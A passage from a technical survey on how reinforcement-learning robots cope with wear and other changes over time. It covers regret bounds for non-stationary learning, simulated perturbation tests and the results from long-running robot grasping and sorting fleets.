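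One step-size schedule between the two extremes, from the theory of Q-learning, uses (H + 1)/(H + t) for the t-th try of an action in a task of H steps. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, note that this puts nearly all the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the data. For a 100-step task, this is the latest 100 tries out of 10,000, but the latest 10,000 out of a million, so the robot's estimates respond more slowly to change the longer it works.

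### Old records in the replay buffer

Deep reinforcement learning often keeps the learning rate constant, which avoids the problem of shrinking steps, but the replay buffer still averages old experience with new. Although the algorithm recomputes the value of the next state s′ whenever it samples a record, s′ stays as it was recorded. For example, a grasp recorded with fresh pads still ends with the object in the hand, even if the same grasp would drop it now that the pads are worn.

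Take the light and firm grips from the first section. With fresh pads they held 90% and 80% of objects, and with worn pads 50% and 75%. Suppose the buffer holds the latest 100,000 grasps, nearly all of them light, and the pads tear in one afternoon. The few firm grasps in the buffer still show 80%. The average for the light grip drops to that level only when a quarter of the buffer is new:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

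At one grasp a minute, collecting 25,000 new grasps takes more than 17 days. During that time the robot drops about 6,250 objects that the firm grip would have held. A smaller buffer shortens the delay but discards records that are still valid, such as records of how to reach into a corner of the bin.

A model fitted to a mix of old and new records can even describe a machine that has never existed. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, construct an example with two positions and two commands in each. At any moment, one command moves the machine to the other position and the other does nothing, but occasionally the two swap roles. The machine sends the useless command almost every time. If each period lasts 1,000 steps, the records after four periods show that one command in each position worked once in 1,001 tries and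 the other never worked. A model fitted to these records implies that changing position takes about 1,000 steps, although the right command would have done it in one step at any moment. Cheung and colleagues chose the sequence of commands to produce this result, so the example shows that averaging can mislead this badly, but not how often it does.

On-policy algorithms discard old records, so they avoid this particular problem, but fresh data alone did not guarantee adaptation in one set of experiments. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several algorithms on six simulated tasks that changed during training. PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, earned the highest average reward on three of them, but it failed to learn a fourth, and its reward dropped sharply late in training on a fifth.

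### A better action that the robot no longer tries

A robot can detect that another action has become better only by trying it. One common rule picks a random action with some probability, called the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Designers usually start with a high exploration rate and lower it during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023), for example, both the exploration rate and the learning rate of a Q-learning algorithm fall to preset cut-off values. Lowering the exploration rate helps on a fixed task because the robot spends fewer attempts on actions that have already proved bad. If the task changes, however, one of those actions may become good, and the robot will rarely try it.

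Suppose a technician fits new pads after the 10,000 attempts in the two-grasp example. Grasp A jumps back to 0.90 and starts to wear again. The robot is using B, and its estimate for A is 0.50, which was correct until the repair. With an exploration rate of 1% split between the two grasps, it tries A about once in 200 attempts. A is the better grasp for the next 3,750 attempts, but the robot tries it only about 19 times in that period. With a step size of 0.01, this raises the estimate to only about 0.56. The robot therefore stays with B and loses another 281 grasps, and it will lose about as many after every later change of pads.

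An exploration rate of 20% would produce 20 times as many tries, but one attempt in ten would go to whichever grasp is worse for as long as the robot is in use.

In tests by Störck and colleagues, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, failed to adapt. They think the likely reason is its exploration schedule, which was not designed for changing environments. They did not test that explanation separately, and outdated records in DQN's replay buffer also hinder its learning.

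### High values that nothing corrects

The robot avoids actions whose value it underestimates, so those errors persist. It usually corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting less than expected, but wear can prevent this by putting the overvalued state out of reach.

Störck and colleagues show this with MountainCar, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. The researchers gradually reduced the engine's power over a million training steps. The old swing pattern no longer reached the flag, and DQN's value estimates for the states around the flag became far too high. Each step in this task subtracts one point, so no state has a true value above zero.

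Errors in value estimates can come from old information, either in the replay buffer or in the network's parameters, or from a lack of information. A table keeps its old value for a state that the robot no longer visits, but a neural network's output for that state can drift, because every update for one state also shifts the output for others. The Bellman update can then spread the error, because it uses the network's own estimate for the next state. An inflated value for one state therefore also raises the values of states that, according to old records, lead to it.

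Standard precautions helped only partly. Weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, did not prevent the problem. Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, made it smaller. The problem disappeared with a bounded activation function, which limits the output of each artificial neuron. The researchers believe the problem arises because the network keeps learning from its own estimates for much longer than usual. They propose a form of deliberate forgetting that pulls the values of randomly chosen states towards a neutral number.

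### Small changes over a long horizon

Wear can matter even when it barely changes any single step. Let ε be the total variation distance between the old and new dynamics, meaning the largest amount of probability that wear moves from one set of next states to another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stay the same, the value of a fixed policy can change by up to

γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, and the highest possible value is 100. A change of one part in a thousand per step can therefore reduce the value by almost a tenth of that maximum.

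This is a worst case, and even slightly too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic formula counts some of the displaced probability more than once. Their exact limit is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 9.0 for the same numbers. They also give a two-state example that reaches it. In robot terms, a walking robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and when new it never falls. After some wear it falls with probability 0.001 per step and cannot get up again. The value of walking drops from 100 to about 91.

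Suppose instead that the robot stumbles, loses the reward for one step and walks on. The same ε then lowers the value by about 0.1 rather than 9. So the value lost to a given amount of wear depends heavily on whether the robot can recover. For example, an arm can try again if it drops a part back into the bin, but not if the part falls behind the conveyor.

Lobel and Parr's limit applies to one policy on two versions of the robot. A policy that was optimal before the wear can fall short of the new best policy by up to twice that limit. For tasks that end when the robot reaches a goal, *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) gives a related bound on how much the lowest achievable cost can change. If every step costs the same, the effect of a change in the dynamics can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a robot that finishes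 its task with probability 0.010 at each step needs 100 steps on average. If wear lowers that probability to 0.009, it needs about 111.

### How fast may a robot change?

If the best policy keeps changing, a learning robot will always lose something. Theorists measure the loss as dynamic regret. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, write the expected reward of policy π in round t as fₜ(π) and the highest expected reward available in that round as fₜ*. The expected dynamic regret over T rounds is then

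Σₜ ( fₜ* − fₜ(πₜ) ),

where πₜ is the policy the robot used in round t. A round can be one grasp or one whole task.

Ordinary (static) regret compares the robot with the best *single* policy over the whole period, and it can be zero even when the robot adapts slowly. In the two-grasp example, the robot that takes plain averages uses A for 7,500 attempts and B for 2,500, and succeeds 5,625 + 1,875 = 7,500 times on average. A robot that always used B, the better single choice over the whole period, would also average 7,500 successes. The static regret is zero, although the dynamic regret is 281.

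How small dynamic regret can be depends on the variation budget, usually written Δ, which is the total amount of change described in the first section. In the two-grasp example, Δ is 0.40, the total fall in A's success rate. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound in terms of Δ for general reinforcement learning.

Algorithms with such guarantees forget on purpose, in one of two main ways. A *sliding window* keeps only the latest W observations. A *restart* erases everything at certain times and begins again. Both require a compromise. Averaging W noisy outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√W, so a longer memory reduces noise. But if the environment changes by c per attempt, the data in the window are out of date by up to cW. The two errors are equal when

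W = c^(−2/3),

and each is then c^(1/3). With c = 0.00004, as in the two-grasp example, the window is about 855 attempts and each error is about 0.034. Added up over T attempts, an error of this size gives a regret of about c^(1/3) T, which is the same as Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) because c = Δ/T.

The sliding-window algorithm of Cheung and colleagues keeps regret below about

D S^(2/3) A^(1/2) (Δ + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4),

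leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the largest diameter, the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. To avoid the error in their two-command example, the algorithm allows for transition probabilities further from the recorded average than chance alone would explain. It therefore keeps trying routes that seem closed in the records.

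Mao and colleagues use restarts. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, divides the robot's working life into equal periods. At the start of each one, it sets every action's value to the highest possible number and erases all its counts. It then learns by Q-learning, with a bonus for actions that it has tried only a few times. For tasks of H steps, its regret stays below about

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3).

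They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, some changing environment causes regret of at least the same order, except that H^(2/3) replaces H.

Choosing the window or the restart schedule requires knowing Δ, which nobody knows for a new robot. Both groups offer versions that learn the window or schedule by trial and error. Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, also adapts to the number of changes. It runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm with different planned durations, so that short runs detect large changes quickly and long runs detect small ones. It restarts when its tests find a change. In the table, L is the number of changes plus one. The settings differ in detail, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

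| Source | How the algorithm forgets | Regret, in terms of Δ, L and T | Needs Δ in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Sliding window | (Δ + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | Yes |
| Cheung and colleagues | Sliding window that tunes itself | (Δ + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Scheduled restarts | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | Restarts with a learned schedule | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | No |
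| Wei and Luo | Restarts when tests detect a change | The smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Lower limit for any algorithm | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | – |

In a stationary environment, regret can grow as slowly as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The same happens if a robot wears quickly at first and then stabilizes. But if wear continues at a constant rate, then Δ = cT and

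Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) = (cT)^(1/3) T^(2/3) = c^(1/3) T.

The loss per step is c^(1/3), however long the robot works. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, also point out that when gradual change never fades, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to time. Because of the cube root, pads that last eight times as long only halve the loss per step.

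Regular repairs lead to a similar result. Suppose the robot changes only through sudden events, one every 10,000 attempts. The bound √(LT) then allows a loss of about √(1/10,000) = 0.01 per attempt, which also does not shrink with time.

These rates describe the worst case, and actual wear may cause much smaller losses. For the two-grasp example, c^(1/3) is 0.034, or about 340 grasps in 10,000, whereas a constant step size of 0.01 lost only about 12. The two grasps were nearly equal only for a short time, so a noisy estimate rarely led to a serious mistake. Mao and colleagues' lower limit comes from an environment that stays fixed for a while and then turns into a new problem, for which earlier learning is useless. A worn gripper still works mostly as it did before, so a robot that reused what had not changed could do better than the limit suggests, but these algorithms are not designed to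 do that.

### What the guarantees are worth in practice

MASTER has some of the strongest guarantees of these algorithms, but Gerogiannis and colleagues found that those guarantees are uninformative over any realistic working life. MASTER restarts when a measured gap in reward exceeds a threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1, but in shorter runs the threshold is above 1. The researchers prove that the tests cannot detect any change unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. For a choice between two options, like grasps A and B, the minimum is 143 billion rounds, which would take about 270,000 years at one grasp a minute. MASTER's bound on regret is also larger than T, the most the robot could lose, for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

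In practice, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random times. In simulations of choices between a few options with sudden changes, simpler methods based on quickest change detection did consistently better than MASTER. Quickest change detection is a family of statistical tests designed to detect a change soon after it happens.

RestartQ-UCB has done better in simulation, at least on a problem that suits it. Mao and colleagues tested it on a combination lock task, where the right sequence of actions is very hard to find. When the lock changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts and 2.52 times as much as an algorithm that restarted but explored at random, so restarting was not enough without a good way to explore again. A later study, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports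 "a significant gap between theory and practice" for RestartQ-UCB. One reason is that each restart discards everything the algorithm has learned, even though most problems have some structure it could exploit.

### Why the results do not carry over to robots

Most of these results assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. An arm with six joints has a million states if the range of each joint is divided into ten positions. With ten actions and the wear rate from the two-grasp example, the factor (SAc)^(1/3) in Mao and colleagues' bound is about 7.4 per step, before multiplying by the length of the task. Since a robot cannot lose more than 1 per step, the bound guarantees nothing. Adding a camera makes the number of states far larger.

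Some of the theory replaces the table with a linear function of features that the designer supplies. A deep network learns its own features. Resetting a table entry affects only one state and one action, but resetting a network also erases its ability to recognize a mug, which has nothing to do with the finger pads. Keeping the network's parameters means old experience still influences every new estimate. Long training can also take away some of a network's ability to learn, a problem tables don't have.

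The exploration bonuses are also hard to apply to a robot. They depend on how often the robot has tried an action in a given state, but a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice. An algorithm can estimate how familiar an image is, but the proofs for tabular methods do not cover that estimate. After each restart, RestartQ-UCB treats every action as potentially excellent until the robot has tried it. In a simulator this uses computing time, but on a robot it would lead to poor grasps and violent movements, which add wear.

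Cheung and colleagues also assume that the dynamics change independently of the policy, which rules out that extra wear because the robot causes it. When a robot causes its own wear, even low dynamic regret is a doubtful goal. The imaginary robot from the previous section wears out its motors by running every day. If dynamic regret compares its reward each day only with the best it could earn in its present condition, the robot has no regret, even though it would have earned far more reward over a year by walking.

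## How much performance do controlled tests show is lost?

The limits in the previous section describe the worst case, so the actual loss could be anything from negligible to total. Measuring it requires changing one thing about the robot, keeping everything else the same and comparing the scores. A large experiment of this kind used simulated robots, whose limbs and joints researchers can alter freely. On real hardware, the closest equivalent moved trained policies from one robot to another of the same design.

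### Altering a simulated robot

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used four simulated tasks in their 2020 study. In the simplest, a cart must swing up a hinged pole and balance it, using one motor command per step. In the other three, a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body must walk, and the humanoid needs 21 commands per step.

The researchers trained two off-policy algorithms on each task. D4PG learns a policy that picks one definite action for each observation, and improves it by following the slope of the value function. DMPO learns a policy that picks actions at random, and gradually makes the higher-valued ones more likely. They used five random seeds and trained for 30,000 episodes per run.

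In the study's first experiment, researchers trained policies on unaltered bodies, then changed one physical property at a time and tested the finished D4PG policy. The properties included the pole's length and mass, the damping in the joints, the friction between feet and floor, and the size of the humanoid's head. Many of these changes made the policy fail completely. The study presents the results as graphs and gives no average loss.

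Because only one property changed, the cause of each failure is clear. However, the researchers chose the size of the changes, so the failures don't show how much performance a worn robot would lose. Wear does change damping and foot friction, but not the length of a robot's thigh.

In the second experiment, a property kept changing during training, so the algorithms could respond to it. The researchers chose properties they expected to alter the best policy: pole length for the cart, leg dimensions for the two-legged and four-legged walkers, and joint damping for the humanoid. In the *uniform* version, each episode's value was drawn at random from a fixed range. The *cyclic* version used the simulated wear and repair from the first section, in which the value rose from episode to episode in random steps to the top of the range, then jumped back to the bottom.

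Each task had four difficulty levels. The table lists the levels for the pole, whose normal length is 1.0. The last column is an estimate from the average step, which is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

| Level | Range of pole lengths | Standard deviation of the cyclic steps | Episodes between "repairs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.02 | about 13 |
| 2 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.10 | about 13 |
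| 3 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.15 | about 16 |
| 4 | 0.3–3.0 | 0.20 | about 18 |

Wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks. With the mildest level by itself, the algorithms still came close to their best performance.

The simulated wear cycles are much shorter than real ones. In 30,000 episodes, the cart went through roughly 2,000 rounds of decay and repair. A robot that needs new finger pads every two weeks would take about 77 years to go through that many. D4PG's replay buffer held two million steps, or 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so it covered more than 100 cycles at once.

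The policy also received no measurement of the pole's length and had no memory of earlier steps, so it had to find one compromise for all lengths. This is close to domain randomization, which trains one policy across many randomly varied conditions so that it works in all of them. The slower learning therefore mainly reflects how hard it is to find such a compromise, and is weak evidence of how far a learning robot falls behind when its parts wear out over months.

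The levels are also hard to compare between tasks. The study lists the humanoid's normal joint damping as 0.1, but the mildest test level raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, at least six times as much. On the industrial arms in the second section, a cold joint had at most about 70% more friction than a warm one. Damping and friction are different quantities, but these figures suggest that the humanoid test is much harsher than the effect of cold on those arms.

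Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also simulated faulty sensors. Some got stuck at their last reading for a while, and others dropped out and sent a default value of zero. Both faults significantly lowered the final score, even though the algorithms trained with them from the start. At low fault levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, possibly because a slightly old reading is usually closer to the true value than zero is.

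The study tested a changing property combined with delays, noise, faulty sensors and other difficulties. At the mildest settings, D4PG's average score fell from 860 to 482 on the cart and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid, though each difficulty had done little harm by itself. An aging robot can develop several faults at once, so testing one fault at a time may underestimate the loss. But the combined test includes difficulties unrelated to aging, such as extra observations made of random numbers, so the drop cannot be attributed to drift alone.

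### Losses in more recent simulations

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) has more precise figures, although it tests sudden changes during a task rather than wear. The researchers tested fourteen pretrained policies twice on the same 8,000 cases, once unchanged and once with a controlled change partway through. All fourteen did worse with the change. Cosmos-Policy's success rate, for example, fell from 77.4% to 59.3%.

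Pairing the cases also shows losses that the average hides. MolmoAct2, the most successful policy after the change, lost 13.4 percentage points overall but failed in 20.8% of the cases it had solved before. The two figures differ partly because it also solved some cases it had previously failed. SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop, but only because it had solved few cases (26.1%) before the change. The change made it fail in more than half of those.

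*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) comes closer to testing wear, because its simulated robots have weakened joints. It compares an ordinary policy with one that receives information about each joint's health. With weakened joints, the second policy earned 5.6% to 13.5% more reward on three robot-arm tasks. On two legged robots walking on flat ground, the gains reached 191.6% and 250.1%.

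These gains measure only the loss that a better policy can avoid, which is part of the full performance difference between a healthy robot and a damaged one. The larger gains for legged robots fit the earlier point about recovery, but the comparison is rough because reward scales differ between tasks.

### Moving a policy to an identical robot

Javed and colleagues ran tests on real hardware using Physical Atari, their joystick robot. They trained agents on six games for six hours each and saved the policies, then tested each policy on the robot and joystick it had learned with and on a second robot and joystick of the same design. Based on their listed settings, each test lasted 50,000 frames, or about 28 minutes.

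The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Javed and colleagues plot the reward rate (the average reward per frame) but don't state the size of the drop in the text. Their graph for Pong spans rates from −0.0129 to 0.0059. At 30 frames a second, that range runs from a net loss of 23 points a minute to a net gain of about 11.

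The drop was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy on the second robot moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The whole system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, during which the game advances about ten frames. A policy that has learned to allow for one robot's delay can miss if another robot responds slightly earlier or later.

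Wear could plausibly cause a similar mismatch. Each servo turns only about 7 to 12 degrees to push the joystick from neutral to one side. One degree of play in a worn joint would take up roughly a tenth of that movement, so the joystick would respond later. This is an inference from the robot's settings that the experiment did not test.

If chance alone had decided which robot did better in each game, the second robot would have done worse in all six only 1 time in 64, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the second robot might have been slightly worse at the games whatever policy it ran. Training policies on the second robot and testing them on the first would show whether this was the case, but Javed and colleagues do not describe such a test.

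They did test whether further learning helps. In Pong and Kangaroo, they switched robots after six hours and let the agent keep learning for about six more. The switch lowered the reward, and further learning raised it again. The evidence is thin, with three runs in one game and two in the other. The agent might have improved without any switch, so the graphs include runs that continued on the original robot for comparison. In the text, they report the improvement but not whether the agents on the new robot caught up with those runs.

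The algorithm kept its exploration rate fixed at about 1.6% and drew four of the 16 records in each training batch from the latest experience. Both features should help with change, but Javed and colleagues did not test how much either contributed to the recovery.

The body swap involves real friction, delays and manufacturing differences, which a simulation can easily miss. But the differences between two new robots come from manufacturing and assembly, and wear could cause larger or smaller ones. The swap is also sudden. A robot that keeps learning might adapt to gradual wear without a visible drop in performance, while a frozen policy would lose a little more each week.

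Changing the body can also change which policy is best. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation and tried ten of them on their four-legged robot for ten minutes each. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation was the sixth fastest on the real robot. Some of the change in ranking may be due to the robot's cable, which tangled more often with the weaker policies. Still, an engineer who picked the best of several policies for a new robot might have to compare them again once the robot has worn.

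### Following one robot as it ages

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed one reinforcement-learning policy on one robot until wear affected its performance. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), most benchmarks last seconds or minutes. Its examples of long operation include a robot that made espresso for 13 hours.

*Machines that know they are aging* (2026) follows a long decline, but only in simulation. Its autonomous marine vehicle performs well early in a mission, then steadily worse as its battery and sensors wear. The result depends on the rate of wear the researchers assumed.

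*AutoEval* (2025) reports the closest hardware test. Its system tests robot policies day and night with little human help, using a trained image classifier to score each attempt and a separate policy to put the objects back. The researchers tested two frozen policies on a robot arm costing less than $3,500, then repeated the tests two months later, after about 200 hours of operation. Both policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The table shows their successes in 50 attempts at each task.

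| Policy | Task | First test | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Open a drawer | 39 | 40 |
| OpenVLA | Close a drawer | 48 | 46 |
| OpenVLA | Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 4 | 1 |
| Open π₀ | Open a drawer | 30 | 29 |
| Open π₀ | Close a drawer | 45 | 46 |
| Open π₀ | Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 9 | 7 |

Total successes fell from 175 to 169 out of 300, or from 58.3% to 56.3%. The margin of error on this difference is between five and six percentage points, so the result is compatible with no change and also with a real loss of five points.

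Several features of the setup reduced wear or kept it from affecting the scores. The software limited the force on each joint, and a lamp kept the lighting constant. The arm finished each movement before the policy chose the next one, so slower motors would have mattered less. The system also repeated any attempt in which a motor failed and excluded the failed one from the results, so more frequent failures from worn motors would not have lowered the success rate.

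Heat had a clearer effect than two months of use. When the researchers ran Open π₀ on the drawer-opening task for about 11 hours, its results stayed within normal variation for roughly eight hours and then worsened. They attribute this to overheating motors and now pause the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. As with gearbox friction, testers could therefore mistake the effect of heat for wear.

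Repairs may cause a similar problem. During the hardware study in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), the researchers had to re-seat the robot's wrist link after two of the five sessions. Under one test condition, the success rate was 81% before the repair and 75% and 80% afterwards. Under the other, it was 71% before and 60% afterwards. Five sessions are too few to separate the effect of the repair from chance. The researchers use the distance the joints travel as a stand-in for wear, but have not yet related it to motor current or temperature.

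A larger aging test would be practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 80% to 75%, a test needs about 1,100 attempts on the new robot and another 1,100 on the worn one. The system in *AutoEval* ran about 850 attempts a day, so these 2,200 attempts would take less than three days. However, finger pads could partly wear during the first 1,100 attempts, since one robot's fingers had degraded after 800 grasps.

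## What happened to robot fleets trained over months?

Controlled aging tests are lacking, but several fleets have worked for months while their shared policies kept learning. Teams at Google and related companies described four of them between 2016 and 2023. The teams wanted to teach robots to grasp and sort, not to measure wear. They also changed the software, the objects and sometimes the building, so it is hard to trace a result to one cause. The fleets still show how learning proceeded on hardware that nobody held constant.

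### Fourteen arms with unevenly worn fingers

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had between 6 and 14 arms pick household and office objects out of metal bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. People only swapped the objects and switched the system on.

The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. Two to five times a second, the software scored a batch of possible movements and chose the best. Levine and colleagues interpret this as a form of reinforcement learning, with the estimated chance of success as the Q-value.

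About half of the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The rest used the latest network, trained on all the data collected so far. The researchers updated it four times. By the end, around 70% of attempts succeeded, even though one decision in ten was still random.

The arms started with identical hardware, but their gripper fingers wore down during the project, and photographs from the end show grippers that differ visibly in shape. The cameras also sat at slightly different angles. Levine and colleagues regarded this variety as useful for training and did not measure how much the wear reduced any one arm's performance.

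Constant correction probably helped the arms cope. The researchers tested a version that picked a grasp from one look at the scene and carried it out without adjustment. It failed in 43 of 100 attempts, compared with 20 for the version that kept correcting itself. They list differences in gripper shape, objects that moved and imprecise motors among the reasons, so the gap is not a measure of wear.

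### The 5% drop in 800 grasps

The 5% loss from degrading fingers, mentioned in the first section, concerns a policy from a later version of this project. Ibarz and colleagues report it in one sentence, without a curve or the success rate before the drop. It is unclear whether 5% means five percentage points or a twentieth of the original rate. A policy that started at 80% would fall to 75% in the first case and 76% in the second.

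Eight hundred grasps are also a small sample for detecting such a change. A gap of five points between the first 400 and the last 400 would appear by chance about one time in ten. The word "consistent" suggests that the engineers saw the drop repeatedly, which would make the drop more credible.

The decline can't have continued at that pace. In the 2016 fleet, each arm made at least 57,000 attempts on average. If success had fallen another five points every 800 grasps, a policy that started at 80% would have reached zero after 12,800. Instead, the fleet's success rate rose. The wear may have slowed, people may have replaced fingers, or retraining may have made up for the damage, and the success rates are compatible with all three.

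Ibarz and colleagues describe the walking policies that stopped working within weeks as extreme cases, and name battery level, wear and hardware failure as the main causes of changed dynamics. The earlier point about recovery is consistent with a walking robot failing outright while an arm loses 5%. But this is another brief report without published data.

Their third example concerns the lab's lighting rather than the robots' condition. The ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, and the robots kept collecting images that were very dark, which spoiled some of the data. The engineers recommend spot-checking new data and training on it early to catch such faults. They still favour running robots around the clock, because a policy trained under many kinds of light works better in all of them. Dim images can help a policy as long as the objects remain visible.

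### Seven arms that reused all their data

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a version of Q-learning to train seven industrial arms to grasp objects. The software chooses each action by sampling 64 possibilities, keeping the six with the highest Q-values, and sampling again around those, because a gripper can move in infinitely many ways and the software cannot compare them all.

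The arms made 580,000 grasps over four months, which took about 800 hours of robot time. The researchers ran several experiments in that period, and each reused the data from the one before. At first a simple hand-written program controlled the arms and succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over data collection once its success rate reached 50%.

A policy trained only on the stored grasps picked up 87% of objects it had never seen. The researchers then let the arms make another 28,000 grasps with the policy as it learned, and mixed these with the old data. Success rose to 96%. They suggest that the new grasps corrected values that were too high.

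The new grasps may also have helped because they came from arms in their current condition. They made up less than 5% of all the data, but they were newer than the rest and came from a different policy, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Some of the design choices would have protected the policy from slow drift, although the researchers made them for other reasons. They cropped each training image at a random position, so the network couldn't rely on an exact camera position, and they varied the brightness and contrast. To judge a grasp, the software compared an image of the bin taken before the arm dropped its object with one taken just afterwards. A slowly slipping camera hardly affects that comparison.

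Kalashnikov and colleagues checked some of these judgements. In 714 test grasps by the best policy, the software recorded 28 failures, three of which were actually successes. It therefore mislabelled about 0.4% of successes as failures, which is the quantity n in the second section. They report this for only one test, so nobody knows whether the error rate changed as the arms aged.

### Sixteen months, three labs and a pandemic

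The next project, *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), extended the method to 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing food on a plate. The team collected data from nearly 800,000 attempts at tasks, using six or seven robot arms over 16 months. The final policy succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object and 58% on average across the 12 tasks.

During those months, the project used three lab locations and paused because of COVID-19. Lighting, backgrounds and camera positions varied, and the researchers kept improving the learning algorithm. They trained on every episode, including those from ideas that had turned out badly. They do not list wear among the things that varied.

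Changes in the reward caused the most visible work. A second neural network classified each attempt as a success or failure from images, and new lighting or backgrounds could make it unreliable. The researchers therefore kept labelling images by hand, about 5,000 per task, and retraining the network.

The training software also applied the judge to stored episodes, so an improved judge could correct their old rewards. No similar method can update the dynamics recorded in those episodes.

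### Robots that sorted office waste

Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, took this approach out of the laboratory. Their one-armed, wheeled robots moved misplaced objects between recycling, compost and landfill bins. Twenty robots practised in "robot classrooms", and 23 served 30 waste stations in three office buildings. The project gathered 9,527 hours of experience over 24 months.

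Each week the robots collected a new batch of data. The researchers then trained the policy on all the data so far, including simulated attempts, and sent the updated policy back to the fleet. They considered it impractical to update the policy after every attempt. People labelled the classroom episodes from images, so a worn gripper that closed further than it used to could not distort the reward.

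In the classrooms, performance rose with the amount of data. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the misplaced objects in the test scenes, and one also trained on all the real data sorted 84%. For scenes with unfamiliar objects, the largest improvement came from using all of the real data instead of half.

The results in the offices were the opposite. Herzog and colleagues measured contamination, the weight of objects in the wrong bins, before and after the robots worked.

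| Period | Length | Station visits | Reduction in contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 days | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 days | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 days | 277 | 39% |

The researchers' explanation is that people returned to the offices. During the pandemic the offices were nearly empty and the bins held little. Later the bins overflowed with tightly packed objects, some of them too large for the gripper, such as keyboard packaging. On this account, the robots' surroundings drifted, and situations that had been rare became common. The researchers tried to keep up by recreating the most frequent office scenes in the classrooms and updating them periodically.

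One test supports this explanation. The researchers set up a classroom-like scene at one station in each building, and the robots succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 92.7% in the classrooms. Moving to an office made almost no difference when the waste was similar. But the test compared places rather than dates, so it does not rule out an effect of wear.

Several other things differed between the periods:

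- The robots were older in the last period, and weekly retraining had changed their policy.
- The two earlier periods overlap by about three months, which suggests that they took place in different buildings.
- The last period fell in spring and summer, when there is more daylight.
- Contamination is a weight, so one full bottle can count for more than dozens of napkins.
- The table covers 343 visits, about 9% of the 3,803 that the robots made in all.

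The 53% is the least certain figure because it comes from the fewest visits. If the reduction varied from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error would be about 9 points for 15 visits, 5 for 51 and 2 for 277. The drop from 52% to 39% would then probably be real, but the 53% would add little evidence.

Fuller bins can also lower the percentage even if the robot works as well as before. In the classroom tests, a robot had 20 attempts per scene. If office visits had a similar limit and half of the attempts succeeded, the robot would move ten objects per visit. That is 83% of 12 misplaced objects but 40% of 25.

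The return of office workers is still the most plausible main cause, because daily visits rose more than eightfold from the busier of the earlier periods. Wear may also have contributed, but there is no way to estimate how much from the data. Engineers could have learned more by alternating a saved early policy with the current one on the same robots.

Weekly retraining did not prevent the fall, probably in part because only about 6% of the real episodes came from the offices (32,500, compared with 540,000 from the classrooms). Herzog and colleagues list this reliance on the classrooms as a limitation. The policy kept improving on the scenes it practised, but the bins it had to sort became harder.

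### How much did each robot work?

The length of these projects in calendar time overstates how hard they were on the robots. Dividing the recorded work by the number of robots gives a rough estimate of how much each one did.

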